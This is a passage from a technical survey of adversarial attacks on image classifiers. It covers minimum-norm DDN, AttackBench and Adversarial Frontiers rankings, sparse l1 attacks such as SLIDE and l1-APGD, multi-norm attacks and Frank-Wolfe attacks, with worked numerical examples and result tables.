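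An attack that rescales the perturbation before clipping the image to the valid pixel range can end up weaker than its stated budget implies. Suppose pixels must lie between 0 and 1, two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and the perturbation before projection is (0.6, 0.8). Rescaling gives (0.3, 0.4), and clipping the image then reduces this to (0.1, 0.4), which uses only 82% of the budget. Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.5), and rescaling that gives about (0.098, 0.490), which uses the full budget. Both results satisfy the budget and the pixel range.

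### Largest loss or smallest perturbation

So far the attacker has had a fixed budget and has wanted the largest loss within it. A minimum-norm attack has a different aim:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the network misclassifying x + δ.

In the two-class example, the correct class's lead reaches zero at a distance of 12.6/30 = 0.42. A fixed-budget attack should continue to its limit of 0.5, because the loss is still rising. For a minimum-norm attack, going beyond the crossing point makes the perturbation larger than necessary. The boundary ratio doesn't apply to this attack because it has no budget.

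Minimum-norm attacks give more information per image, because one run produces the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. If an attacker has the smallest successful perturbation for each image, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose smallest perturbation exceeds that budget.

The problem is also harder. As Rony and colleagues point out, a limit on ‖δ‖ is easy to enforce by projection, but no simple projection leads to the set of images that a network misclassifies. The leading method before theirs, published by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2017, replaced the constraint with a penalty. It minimized

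‖δ‖₂² + C·f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the correct class still leads. If C is too small, the attack fails. If C is too large, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large perturbation. On MNIST, the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, so the Carlini-Wagner attack searched for C separately on each image. Its standard setting allowed nine values of C with up to 10,000 iterations each.

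### DDN: separating direction from size

The attack of Rony and colleagues, called decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no penalty to tune. It keeps a target length r, which starts at 1, and repeats three operations:

1. Take a normalized step, δ ← δ + αg/‖g‖₂.
2. If the image before this step already fooled the network, shrink the target length, r ← (1 − γ)r. Otherwise let it grow, r ← (1 + γ)r.
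3. Set the perturbation to that length, δ ← rδ/‖δ‖₂, and clip the image to the pixel range.

At the end, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the network. The default γ is 0.05, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. (Anyone coding this from the printed algorithm should note that it never stores the rescaled δ for the next step. The paper's text and diagram do start each step from the rescaled point.)

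Suppose δ = (0.3, 0.4), r = 0.5, g = (3, −4) and α = 0.1. The normalized step moves δ to (0.36, 0.32). If the previous image did not fool the network, r becomes 0.525 and δ becomes (0.392, 0.349). If it did, r becomes 0.475 and δ becomes (0.355, 0.316). Both results have the same direction because the gradient step sets it, and the predicted label affects only the length. PGD rescales δ only when it is too long, whereas DDN also stretches it when it is too short.

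The 5% factor is a compromise between range and precision. A hundred successes in a row would shrink r from 1 to 0.006, about the smallest change an image file can store. Once DDN has found the closest point of the decision boundary, the step no longer changes the direction of δ, and the attack alternates between success and failure. Each success and failure together multiply r by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search becomes finer.

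Rony and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using undefended networks:

| Dataset | Attack | Gradient computations | Success | Mean l2 length | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 54,007 | 100% | 1.396 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.456 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 36,009 | 100% | 0.154 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
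| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 21,309 | 100% | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 10 minutes |

DDN needed 300 iterations to reach 100% success on ImageNet. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 iterations, it did worse than DDN on all three datasets, even though they tuned it for each dataset and kept DDN's settings fixed. DeepFool is an older attack that treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. On ImageNet, its median perturbation was smaller than DDN's (0.266 against 0.323), but it failed on 1.5% of images.

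The customary l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is large for an undefended network, at more than three times the average length of the perturbations that DDN needed.

DDN's speed made it practical for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN perturbations of length at most 1 kept 67.6% accuracy under l2 attacks of size 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the published network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison favors DDN because the other network was trained against max-norm attacks. Both figures are now well behind the best models. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, measured 77.1% for the strongest of its 20 CIFAR-10 models under l2 attacks of the same size.

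### Rankings under equal query limits

Papers that introduce attacks often give their own method more computation than its rivals. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same limit of 2,000 queries per image. Each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one query, so an ordinary gradient attack can take about 1,000 steps.

The optimality score compares an attack's curve of accuracy against budget with the best curve from all the attacks combined. An attack scores 100% if it finds the smallest known perturbation for every image. Fixed-budget attacks can also be scored, but they must use their queries to search over budgets, running ten times with larger or smaller values of ε.

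The table gives l2 optimality on CIFAR-10. The average covers five models, including the two shown separately. The Carlini-Wagner average is for the implementation with the highest mean.

| Attack | Average | Undefended model | Model that obscures its gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 98.0% | 83.2% |
| Auto-PGD | 92.9% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 92.2% | 98.9% | 93.9% |
| Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) | 91.7% | 97.9% | 84.0% |
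| Fast minimum-norm (FMN) | 90.8% | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.8% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Single normalized step | 37.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% |

DDN also ranked first for l2 on ImageNet. DDN's first author, Jérôme Rony, helped write AttackBench, but the benchmark's code is public. DDN and Auto-PGD tied on CIFAR-10, but on the slowest model DDN took 278 seconds and Auto-PGD took 709.

Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the top attacks normalize the gradient or apply a similar projection to it, and that none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. They did not test normalization by switching it off, and the attacks differ in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. Normalization is clearly not enough by itself, since the single normalized step ranks near the bottom. Implementation details also matter. On one CIFAR-10 model, two versions of DDN from the same library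 scored 98.0% and 82.4%, apparently because the weaker one rounded each image to whole brightness levels.

*Adversarial Frontiers*, the successor to AttackBench, looks for the combination of minimum-norm attacks that works best within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack most improves the combination per query. The procedure never chose DDN, one of the six l2 attacks available. With 4,000 queries, it gave 1,000 to the augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA, 1,400 to PDGD and 1,600 to a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD.

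This doesn't mean DDN had become a weak attack. In AttackBench, ALMA scored 98.9% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model but only 37.6%, far below DDN, on the one that obscures its gradients. A combination needs attacks that succeed on different images, so an attack with a good average may add little to the others. The new version of Auto-PGD also uses DDN's main idea of shrinking the radius after a success and enlarging it after a failure. Its starting radius comes from a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like the 12.6/30 in the two-class example.

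The chosen l2 combinations did well even at a fixed budget, where AutoAttack should have the advantage. On each of 13 models not used to choose the attacks, the 12,000-query combination lowered robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did, and on average by 1.5 points more. AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries on these models. In the max norm, AutoAttack was still stronger, by 0.2 points on average.

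The choice of budget also affected which defences looked best. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied the l2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. However, all the attacks in its own pool rely on gradients, so its curves can still overstate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

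## The l1 norm: changing few pixels

With an l1 budget of ε, the steepest step changes only the input value whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, and changes it by the full ε. On a CIFAR-10 image with the usual budget of 12, the step changes one colour channel of one pixel by 12. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping to this range removes at least eleven twelfths of the step and of the first-order gain.

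### One value per iteration

Smaller steps avoid this waste but make the attack slow. Each l1 step uses a gradient computed for all 3,072 values but changes only one of them. With steps of 0.5, the attack needs at least 24 iterations to use a budget of 12.

The attack can also get stuck on a value that has already reached its limit. Suppose an image has three values, x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the budget is 1, and the gradient stays at (3, 2, −1). With steps of 0.5, the attack raises the first value to 0.7 and then to 1, where clipping stops it. The first gradient entry is still the largest, so every later step raises the same value to 1.5 and clips it back to 1. When the iterations run out, the attack has used only 0.8 of its budget and hasn't changed the other two values.

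Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, describe this loop and avoid it by choosing only among values that can still move in the desired direction. The attack then no longer gets stuck, but it still changes only one value per iteration.

### Moving the top k values

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed changing many values at once. Their sparse l1 descent attack, SLIDE, repeats four operations:

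1. Compute the gradient, and ignore any value that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to move further out.
2. Find the k remaining values with the largest gradient entries.
3. Move each of them by γ/k in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the step has l1 norm γ.
4. Project the perturbation back onto the l1 ball.

On CIFAR-10, the default is to move the top 1% of values, or 31 values per image. With γ = 2, each moves by about 16 brightness levels.

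This gives up some first-order gain compared with the one-value step, but SLIDE's step is a steepest step for a different norm. Suppose that a step may have l1 norm γ at most and may change no single value by more than γ/k. The attacker must then use at least k values to spend all of γ, and the best choice is the k values with the largest gradient entries, which is SLIDE's step. With k = 1 this is the l1 step, and with k = n it is a sign step. (The section on Frank-Wolfe attacks covers norms with p between 1 and 2, which also spread the step.)

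In the full version of their paper, Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable k, it reached a far higher loss than the one-value step.

The right k depends on the network. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) ran SLIDE with five settings on twelve CIFAR-10 models, using 100 iterations and a budget of 12. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the models, where lower means a stronger attack. The last column is l1-APGD, Croce and Hein's own attack.

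| Model trained against | k = 3 | k = 9 | k = 31 | k = 92 | k = 307 | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max-norm attacks | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% | 8.0% |
| l2 attacks | 49.6% | 40.0% | 35.1% | 47.4% | 67.4% | 30.2% |
| l1 attacks | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |

Three values at a time are much too few for all three models, and moving 307 at a time works very badly on the first two. The default of 31 was the best setting on eight of the twelve models, 92 was best on three, and 3 was best on the remaining model, whose defence obscures its gradients.

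Maini and colleagues drew k at random between 5 and 20 for each update. They found that this randomness reduced gradient masking when they trained models on the attack.

### The steepest step inside the pixel range

All these repairs treat the pixel range as a nuisance to deal with after choosing the step. Croce and Hein instead make it part of the problem. The perturbations that an attacker can really use form the l1 ball cut by the pixel range, so the steepest step should

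maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

A value xᵢ can move in its gradient's direction by at most 1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive and at most xᵢ if gᵢ is negative. The solution moves the values in order of |gᵢ|, starting with the largest, each to its limit until the budget runs out. The last value moves by whatever budget remains.

For x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), g = (3, 2, −1) and ε = 1, the rooms are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The first value increases by 0.8 and the second by 0.1. The third decreases by 0.1, the rest of the budget.

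| Step | Perturbation | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| l1 step, ignoring the pixel range | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| l1 step, clipped to the pixel range | (0.8, 0, 0) | 2.4 |
| Steepest step for the real allowed set | (0.8, 0.1, −0.1) | 2.7 |

No other allowed perturbation gains more. Every unit of change costs the same, so moving budget from a value with a larger gradient entry to one with a smaller entry can only lower the gain, and every value before the last is already full. (Anyone coding this from the paper should sort the gradient entries from largest to smallest, as the proof does. The proposition itself has the order reversed.)

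The same rule appeared earlier in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), as pseudocode for an l1 attack that uses the Frank-Wolfe method. Croce and Hein add an analysis of how many values the step changes.

Suppose that the brightness values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the gradient. Each value can then move by 0.5 on average before it reaches its limit, so an attack with a budget of ε changes about 2ε values. The last value can usually move further than the attack still needs, by a third of a unit on average, which adds about two thirds of a value to the expected count. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 12, Croce and Hein calculate an expected 24.67 changed values. They also prove a simpler lower bound, which is 18.5 here.

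Real images differ from this model. In an MNIST digit with only black and white pixels, each pixel can move by either 0 or 1 in the step's direction, so the steepest step with a budget of 10 changes exactly ten pixels. The calculation still explains why SLIDE did well when it changed 31 values. Tramèr and Boneh chose a sparse step to save iterations, and their default happened to be close to the number that follows from the pixel range.

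An l1 attack pushes pixel values to the limits of the allowed range. The range matters much less under a max-norm budget of 8/255, where it restricts only values within eight levels of black or white.

### Projecting onto both sets at once

SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues first project onto the l1 ball and then clip to the pixel range. The resulting perturbation is always allowed, but clipping can leave part of the budget unused, as in l2 attacks that rescale before clipping.

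Suppose that in the same example an attack produces the perturbation (1, 0.6, −0.4), which has l1 norm 2. Projecting onto the l1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount, here a third, to give (0.667, 0.267, −0.067). The second value can increase by only 0.1, so clipping reduces the perturbation to (0.667, 0.1, −0.067). Its l1 norm is now 0.83, which leaves a sixth of the budget unused.

The exact projection also shrinks every change by a common amount λ, but limits each one to its room before counting what the perturbation costs:

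|δᵢ| = min(|uᵢ| − λ, roomᵢ), or 0 if this is negative,

where u is the perturbation before projection and roomᵢ is now the distance value i can move in the direction of uᵢ. The attacker raises λ from zero until the total falls to ε. In the example, λ = 0.25 gives (0.75, 0.1, −0.15), which uses the whole budget. Its first-order gain is 2.6, against 2.27 for the two projections in turn. Reversing the order, with clipping first, gives (0.7, 0, −0.3). That also spends everything but gains only 2.4.

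Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection never has a smaller l1 norm than the result of applying the two projections in turn, and that it usually has a larger one when the pixel range constrains the result. Both methods take essentially the same time, most of which is spent sorting the values. In a simulation with random images, applying the two projections in turn gave a result far inside the l1 ball when an update changed fewer than 50 values, the range in which SLIDE operates. Switching to the exact projection improved nearly every attack they tested, including SLIDE.

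### l1-APGD

Croce and Hein's l1-APGD combines the exact projection with SLIDE's step, which moves the top k values by equal amounts, and adjusts both k and the step size as it runs. It does not use the steepest step that they derived, because changing about 25 values per iteration would still be slow with only 100 iterations.

The attack starts with k at a fifth of all values, or 614 on CIFAR-10, and a step size of ε. Each chosen value therefore moves by about five brightness levels. After every 4% of the iterations, l1-APGD makes two adjustments:

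- **Sparsity.** It counts the values that the best perturbation so far has changed, and sets k to that number divided by 1.5.
- **Step size.** If k has fallen by more than 5%, the step size returns to ε and the attack restarts from the best point. Otherwise it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10.

If the best perturbation changes 600 values at the first check, for example, k drops from 614 to 400 and the step size stays at ε. Auto-PGD for the other norms shortens its steps based on the loss, whereas l1-APGD does so based on whether the perturbation is still getting sparser. Towards the end of a run, k averages around 2ε, although the algorithm doesn't set this as a target.

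A second version spends the first 30% of the iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the rest in the allowed ball of radius ε, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller ball at each switch. The best perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional edges of the allowed set, which are hard to reach from within it, but the same points are in the interior of the larger balls.

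With 100 iterations, this second version beat SLIDE on eleven of the twelve models. On the two models for which Croce and Hein plot the progress of each attack, 25 iterations of the single-radius version beat 100 iterations of either SLIDE or the attack of Maini and colleagues.

### Defences that had looked stronger

Croce and Hein then built an l1 version of AutoAttack, which combines l1-APGD under two losses with l1 versions of FAB and the random-search Square Attack. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 12, robust accuracy under this attack was lower than the original papers reported for all five defences with published l1 figures.

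| Defence | Reported | l1-AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised contrastive learning | 81.18% | 15.1% | 66.1 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 59.63% | 7.6% | 52.0 |
| Average of three attacks (Maini and colleagues) | 54.0% | 46.8% | 7.2 |
| Multi steepest descent (Maini and colleagues) | 53.0% | 46.5% | 6.5 |
| Learned noise for several attacks | 55.0% | 51.9% | 3.1 |

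The first two defences trained only against max-norm attacks. Croce and Hein could not get the original model for the first and retrained it from the published code, so that comparison is less exact than the others. SLIDE with ten restarts already cut the accuracy of these two models to 19.9% and 13.9%, so most of the overstatement must have come from attacks even weaker than SLIDE. Better handling of the pixel range accounts for only the last few points.

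The l1 AutoAttack can miss adversarial perturbations. It measured a robust accuracy of 60.3% on the model that Croce and Hein trained with l1-APGD, and five older attacks together lowered this to 59.7%. The model had probably overfitted slightly to the attack used in its training.

Every attack that ranks values by their gradients also needs those gradients to be informative. Tramèr and Boneh attacked an MNIST network trained against max-norm attacks, allowing an l1 budget of 10. The network kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The cause is the same kind of pixel thresholding that made l2 PGD miss adversarial examples. The first layer's filters respond only above a brightness of 0.3 or 0.7, so they provide no gradient at black pixels. A max-norm attack with a budget of 0.3 rarely crosses these thresholds and avoids the problem.

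### Training on l1 attacks

Sparse steps have caused more problems in adversarial training than in testing. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on their l1 attack alone. Its accuracy was 69.1% against that attack, but only 8.4% against the Pointwise Attack and 7.9% against all their l1 attacks combined.

Croce and Hein saw a similar failure when they trained a network on ten-step SLIDE. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and l1-APGD. Around the 4,000th training step, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell almost to zero, though it still appeared robust to SLIDE. Researchers had mostly seen this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, when training on single-step attacks. Moving 5% of the values instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but the final robust accuracy was only about 50%, ten points below that of the network trained on l1-APGD.

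They suggest this happens because SLIDE with a fixed k always produces perturbations of similar sparsity, so the network learns to resist only those. Tramèr and Boneh had met the same problem, so they randomly chose the share of values to move, between 0.5% and 20%, and doubled the number of attack steps to 20.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, also blame overfitting to sparse perturbations. Their training method, Fast-EG-l1, drops the top-k step entirely and takes a single step based on Euclidean geometry, even though the budget is in the l1 norm. They report that this avoids the collapse, so the step that matches the norm may be the wrong one to use, at least for training.

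### Does an l1 attack need large changes?

The l1 steepest step concentrates the perturbation as much as the pixel range allows. In 2026, Shirian and colleagues tested whether successful attacks need this concentration. They kept the l1 budget, capped the change to any single value, and projected exactly onto the set that satisfies both limits and the pixel range.

In all 18 combinations of attack and undefended model, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or lower, with a median of 97%. For example, l1-APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50 without a cap, and on 85.0% when no value could change by more than 4/255. Under that cap, a perturbation had to change at least 1,275 values to use the full l1 budget of 20.

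These budgets were fairly small. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues used a budget of 4, a third of the customary 12. A larger budget under the same cap would force the attack to change more values.

The cap has to apply during the attack. On CIFAR-10, l1-APGD succeeded on 46.7% of images when it ran without a cap and the finished perturbation was clipped to 16/255, compared with 92.2% when it respected the cap throughout. For the fast minimum-norm attack, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping at the end leaves unused some of the budget that the attack could have used to change other values. SLIDE loses budget in the same way, on a smaller scale, when it clips to the pixel range.

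In some cases the cap made attacks more successful. On a vision transformer, l1-APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed perturbations that would have succeeded. On the ResNet-50, running l1-APGD five times instead of once reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2. A single run of 100 iterations is evidently not enough to find the best l1 perturbation, even on an undefended network.

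Results on adversarially trained models were more mixed. Against two networks trained on max-norm attacks, l1-APGD fell below 95% of its original success at every cap tested, even the loosest (64/255). This makes sense because a tight cap pushes the attacker towards many small changes, which these networks have learned to resist.

### An attacker with three budgets

A defender rarely knows which norm will constrain an attacker's perturbation. Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation in the max-norm ball, the l2 ball or the l1 ball, each with its own budget. If we ignore the pixel range, the attacker's best gain to first order is the largest of ε∞‖g‖₁ for the max-norm ball, ε₂‖g‖₂ for the l2 ball and ε₁ maxᵢ |gᵢ| for the l1 ball.

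In this approximation, mixing two norms works no better than using the more effective one alone. If an attacker uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other, the total gain is a weighted average of the two separate gains, so it can't exceed the larger. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for linear classifiers, and their mixed attacks on CIFAR-10 networks were no stronger than the better pure attack on each image.

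Tramèr and Boneh also show why one model may be unable to resist every type of attack. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label of +1 or −1, and many weak features, each very slightly correlated with the label. A small max-norm perturbation can shift all the weak features enough to indicate the wrong class, but it barely changes the strong feature. An l1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature. For this data, they prove that no classifier has an average error rate below 50% under the two attacks.

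For training, they proposed running a separate attack for each norm and using either all the resulting images ("avg") or only the one with the highest loss ("max"). Multi steepest descent, the method of Maini and colleagues, makes the choice at every iteration instead:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Take a max-norm step, an l2 step and an l1 step from there, and project each result onto its own ball.
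3. Keep whichever of the three has the highest loss.

All three steps use the same gradient, so each iteration needs only a few extra forward passes. The attack can change norms between iterations, but doing so can erase most of its progress. If the current perturbation has changed a few values by 0.5, projecting it onto a max-norm ball of radius 0.03 reduces each of those changes to 0.03, and the attack will choose the max-norm step only if that single step makes up for the lost progress.

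The CIFAR-10 results were the first for a network trained against all three norms. The budgets were 0.03 for the max norm, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The last column counts an image only if the network withstood every attack in every norm.

| Training | Clean | Max norm | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm attacks only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 attacks only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
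| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

These figures are out of date. Croce and Hein's later l1 figure of 46.5% is below the 47.0% in the last row, and accuracy against all three norms can't exceed the accuracy against any one of them. In 2026, *S2O*, which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reported the best accuracy so far against all three norms at two sets of budgets. Both sets keep the l1 budget at 12. The harder set allows 8/255 in the max norm and 1.5 in l2, three times the l2 budget of Maini and colleagues.

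Multi steepest descent was designed for training, and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) found it weak as a test of finished models. Their alternative chooses among the three steps separately for each input value. On one adversarially trained ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 39.4%, compared with 47.0% for the best single-norm AutoAttack. However, the comparison favours their attack because it projects the values assigned to each norm separately and gives each group a full budget. The combined perturbation can therefore lie outside all three balls.

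## Frank-Wolfe attacks: the same step without projection

The iterated attacks described so far mostly take a step that may leave the allowed set and then project the result back. The Frank-Wolfe method needs no projection. At each iteration it finds the point v of the ball that maximises g·v, which is the steepest step taken from the centre, but with the gradient g computed at the current point. It then moves the perturbation part of the way towards v:

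δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

For the max norm, v is ε sign(g). For l2 it is εg/‖g‖₂, and for l1 it changes a single value by ε. The new δ is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so its norm is at most (1 − γ)ε + γε = ε. Weighted averages also stay inside any other convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the method in 1956. According to Pokutta's *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), it attracted limited attention until about 2013, partly because it converges slowly. Machine-learning researchers then began using it because it handles complicated constraints with little computation. The usual step size is γ = 2/(t + 2), where t counts the steps from 0. The first step therefore has γ = 1 and moves to v, so in the max norm it is FGSM.

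### A two-value example

The loss from the section on deriving the steepest step changes by δ₁ + δ₂ − 2δ₂². With a max-norm budget of 0.5, the best perturbation is (0.5, 0.25), with a gain of 0.625. The table compares Frank-Wolfe, using γ = 2/(t + 2), with sign PGD, using steps of 0.1, on this loss. Both start from zero.

| Step | Frank-Wolfe | Gain | Sign PGD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.180 |
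| 2 | (0.5, −0.167) | 0.278 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.320 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.167) | 0.611 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.420 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.620 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.520 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.033) | 0.531 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.620 |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.167) | 0.611 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.620 |
| 7 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.625 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.620 |

On its sixth step, PGD raises the first value to 0.6 and clips it back to 0.5. Frank-Wolfe averages 0.5 with 0.5, so it doesn't need to clip. Frank-Wolfe hits the exact maximum on step seven by luck, but its moves shrink over time, while PGD with a fixed step keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.3.

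### When the perturbation stays inside the ball

In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) write the final perturbation as a weighted average of all the points v that the attack stepped toward. With γ = 2/(t + 2), the weights are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the example, the second value's gradient had the signs +, −, +, +, −, +, +, so the value ends at (1 − 2 + 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 + 7)/28 = 1/2 of the budget.

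In the max norm, a value therefore ends at the limit only if its gradient had the same sign at every step. The attack's boundary ratio is the share of values that meet this condition. Under PGD, a value can reverse direction and still reach the limit later. In the Frank-Wolfe attack, a single reversal may reduce the final change only slightly. Over 20 steps, a reversal on the first step leaves the value at 99% of ε, and one on the last step leaves it at 81%.

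A constant γ below 1 keeps the perturbation strictly inside the ball even if no sign ever changes. The update adds a step γv and a term −γδ that moves the image back towards the original. If the attack starts from the original image, each step covers a fraction γ of the remaining distance to v, so after T steps no value has moved by more than (1 − (1 − γ)^T)ε. With γ = 0.1, seven steps change each value by at most about 52% of ε.

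### The 2018 attack

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, brought the method to adversarial examples because they expected the pull towards the original image to give smaller perturbations than PGD. They also added momentum. Their attack keeps a running average of gradients,

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,

and chooses v from m instead of g. With their setting of β = 0.9, the average changes slowly. If an entry of m is 1 and the gradient there switches to −1 for good, the sign of m takes seven steps to follow.

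They ran targeted attacks, which try to make the network predict one particular wrong class, on undefended networks. The tests used 1,000 MNIST digits with a max-norm budget of 0.3 and 250 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.05. In the table, "size" is the average max norm of the perturbation.

| Attack | MNIST success | Steps | Size | ImageNet success | Steps | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
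| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| Sign of momentum | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

Frank-Wolfe's apparent main advantage, its small perturbations on ImageNet, comes mostly from the step sizes. With γ = 0.1, five steps could move a value by at most 41% of the 0.05 limit, or about 0.0205, which is close to the measured 0.019. PGD used steps of 0.03 and could reach the limit in two. Chen and colleagues did tune PGD's step size, but the smallest value they tried on ImageNet was 0.01, twice the length of Frank-Wolfe's first step. PGD with shorter steps, stopped at the first success, might have produced small perturbations too. The sign attack with momentum needed almost as few steps as Frank-Wolfe, so momentum probably accounts for most of Frank-Wolfe's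 speed advantage over PGD.

Chen and colleagues also built a black-box version, which estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs at slightly shifted inputs. On ImageNet it succeeded on 98.4% of images with about 15,100 queries per image, compared with 88.0% and 26,300 queries for a PGD attack with estimated gradients.

In later measurements, Frank-Wolfe perturbations ended near the boundary, which counts against the idea that they generally stay away from it. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20 steps with a decreasing γ at ε = 8/255 on three CIFAR-10 architectures. The perturbations' max norm was nearly ε on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their Euclidean length was close to the maximum of ε√n on the adversarially trained networks and lower on the ordinary ones, where more gradient signs changed during the attack.

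For a two-step attack whose first step has γ = 1, the Euclidean length is a fraction

√(1 − 4rγ(1 − γ))

of the maximum, where r is the share of gradient signs that change between the steps and γ is the size of the second step. With γ = 2/3, the fraction is 0.95 if 10% of the signs change and 0.86 if 30% do. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use this length during adversarial training to decide how many attack steps to take. A long perturbation means that the signs hardly change, so extra steps would add little.

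Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.09% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training, compared with 45.38% after 49.8 minutes with ten-step PGD. Much of that reduction in training time is possible without Frank-Wolfe, since training with two-step PGD reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes.

### What the convergence rate measures

Chen and colleagues prove that their attack converges at a rate of O(1/√T), where T is the number of steps. The quantity that shrinks at this rate is the Frank-Wolfe gap, the largest value of g·(v − δ) over all v in the ball. This is the most that the linearised loss could still rise by moving from δ to another allowed point. Since the largest value of g·v is ε‖g‖∗, the gap equals

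ε‖g‖∗ − g·δ,

and the attack gets it almost for free. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no allowed direction raises the loss to first order.

The theorem bounds the smallest gap seen during the run by

√(2C·L·D²·h/T), with C = (3 − β)/(1 − β).

Here L limits how fast the gradient can change, D is the Euclidean diameter of the ball, and h is the difference between the starting loss and the best possible loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Momentum makes the guarantee worse, so any benefit from it is an experimental finding. C rises from 3 without momentum to 21 at β = 0.9, and reaching the same bound then takes seven times as many steps.

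A small gap does not mean that the attack has found a strong perturbation. The gap is zero at every local optimum and is in general unrelated to the distance from the global optimum, as *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) points out. It can also be tiny before the attack takes its first step. In the two-class example from the Euclidean section, the gap at the original image was 0.00005, yet a single normalized step raised the loss by about 2.5.

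The convergence rate is also no reason to prefer Frank-Wolfe to PGD. *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) first proved it for the method without momentum, and notes that projected gradient methods have a similar rate, though for slightly different measures of convergence. Both proofs also assume that the gradient changes smoothly. Chen and colleagues concede that this is false for neural networks in general, but cite evidence that batch normalisation, a standard layer in many networks, makes the loss smoother.

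### Where avoiding projection helps

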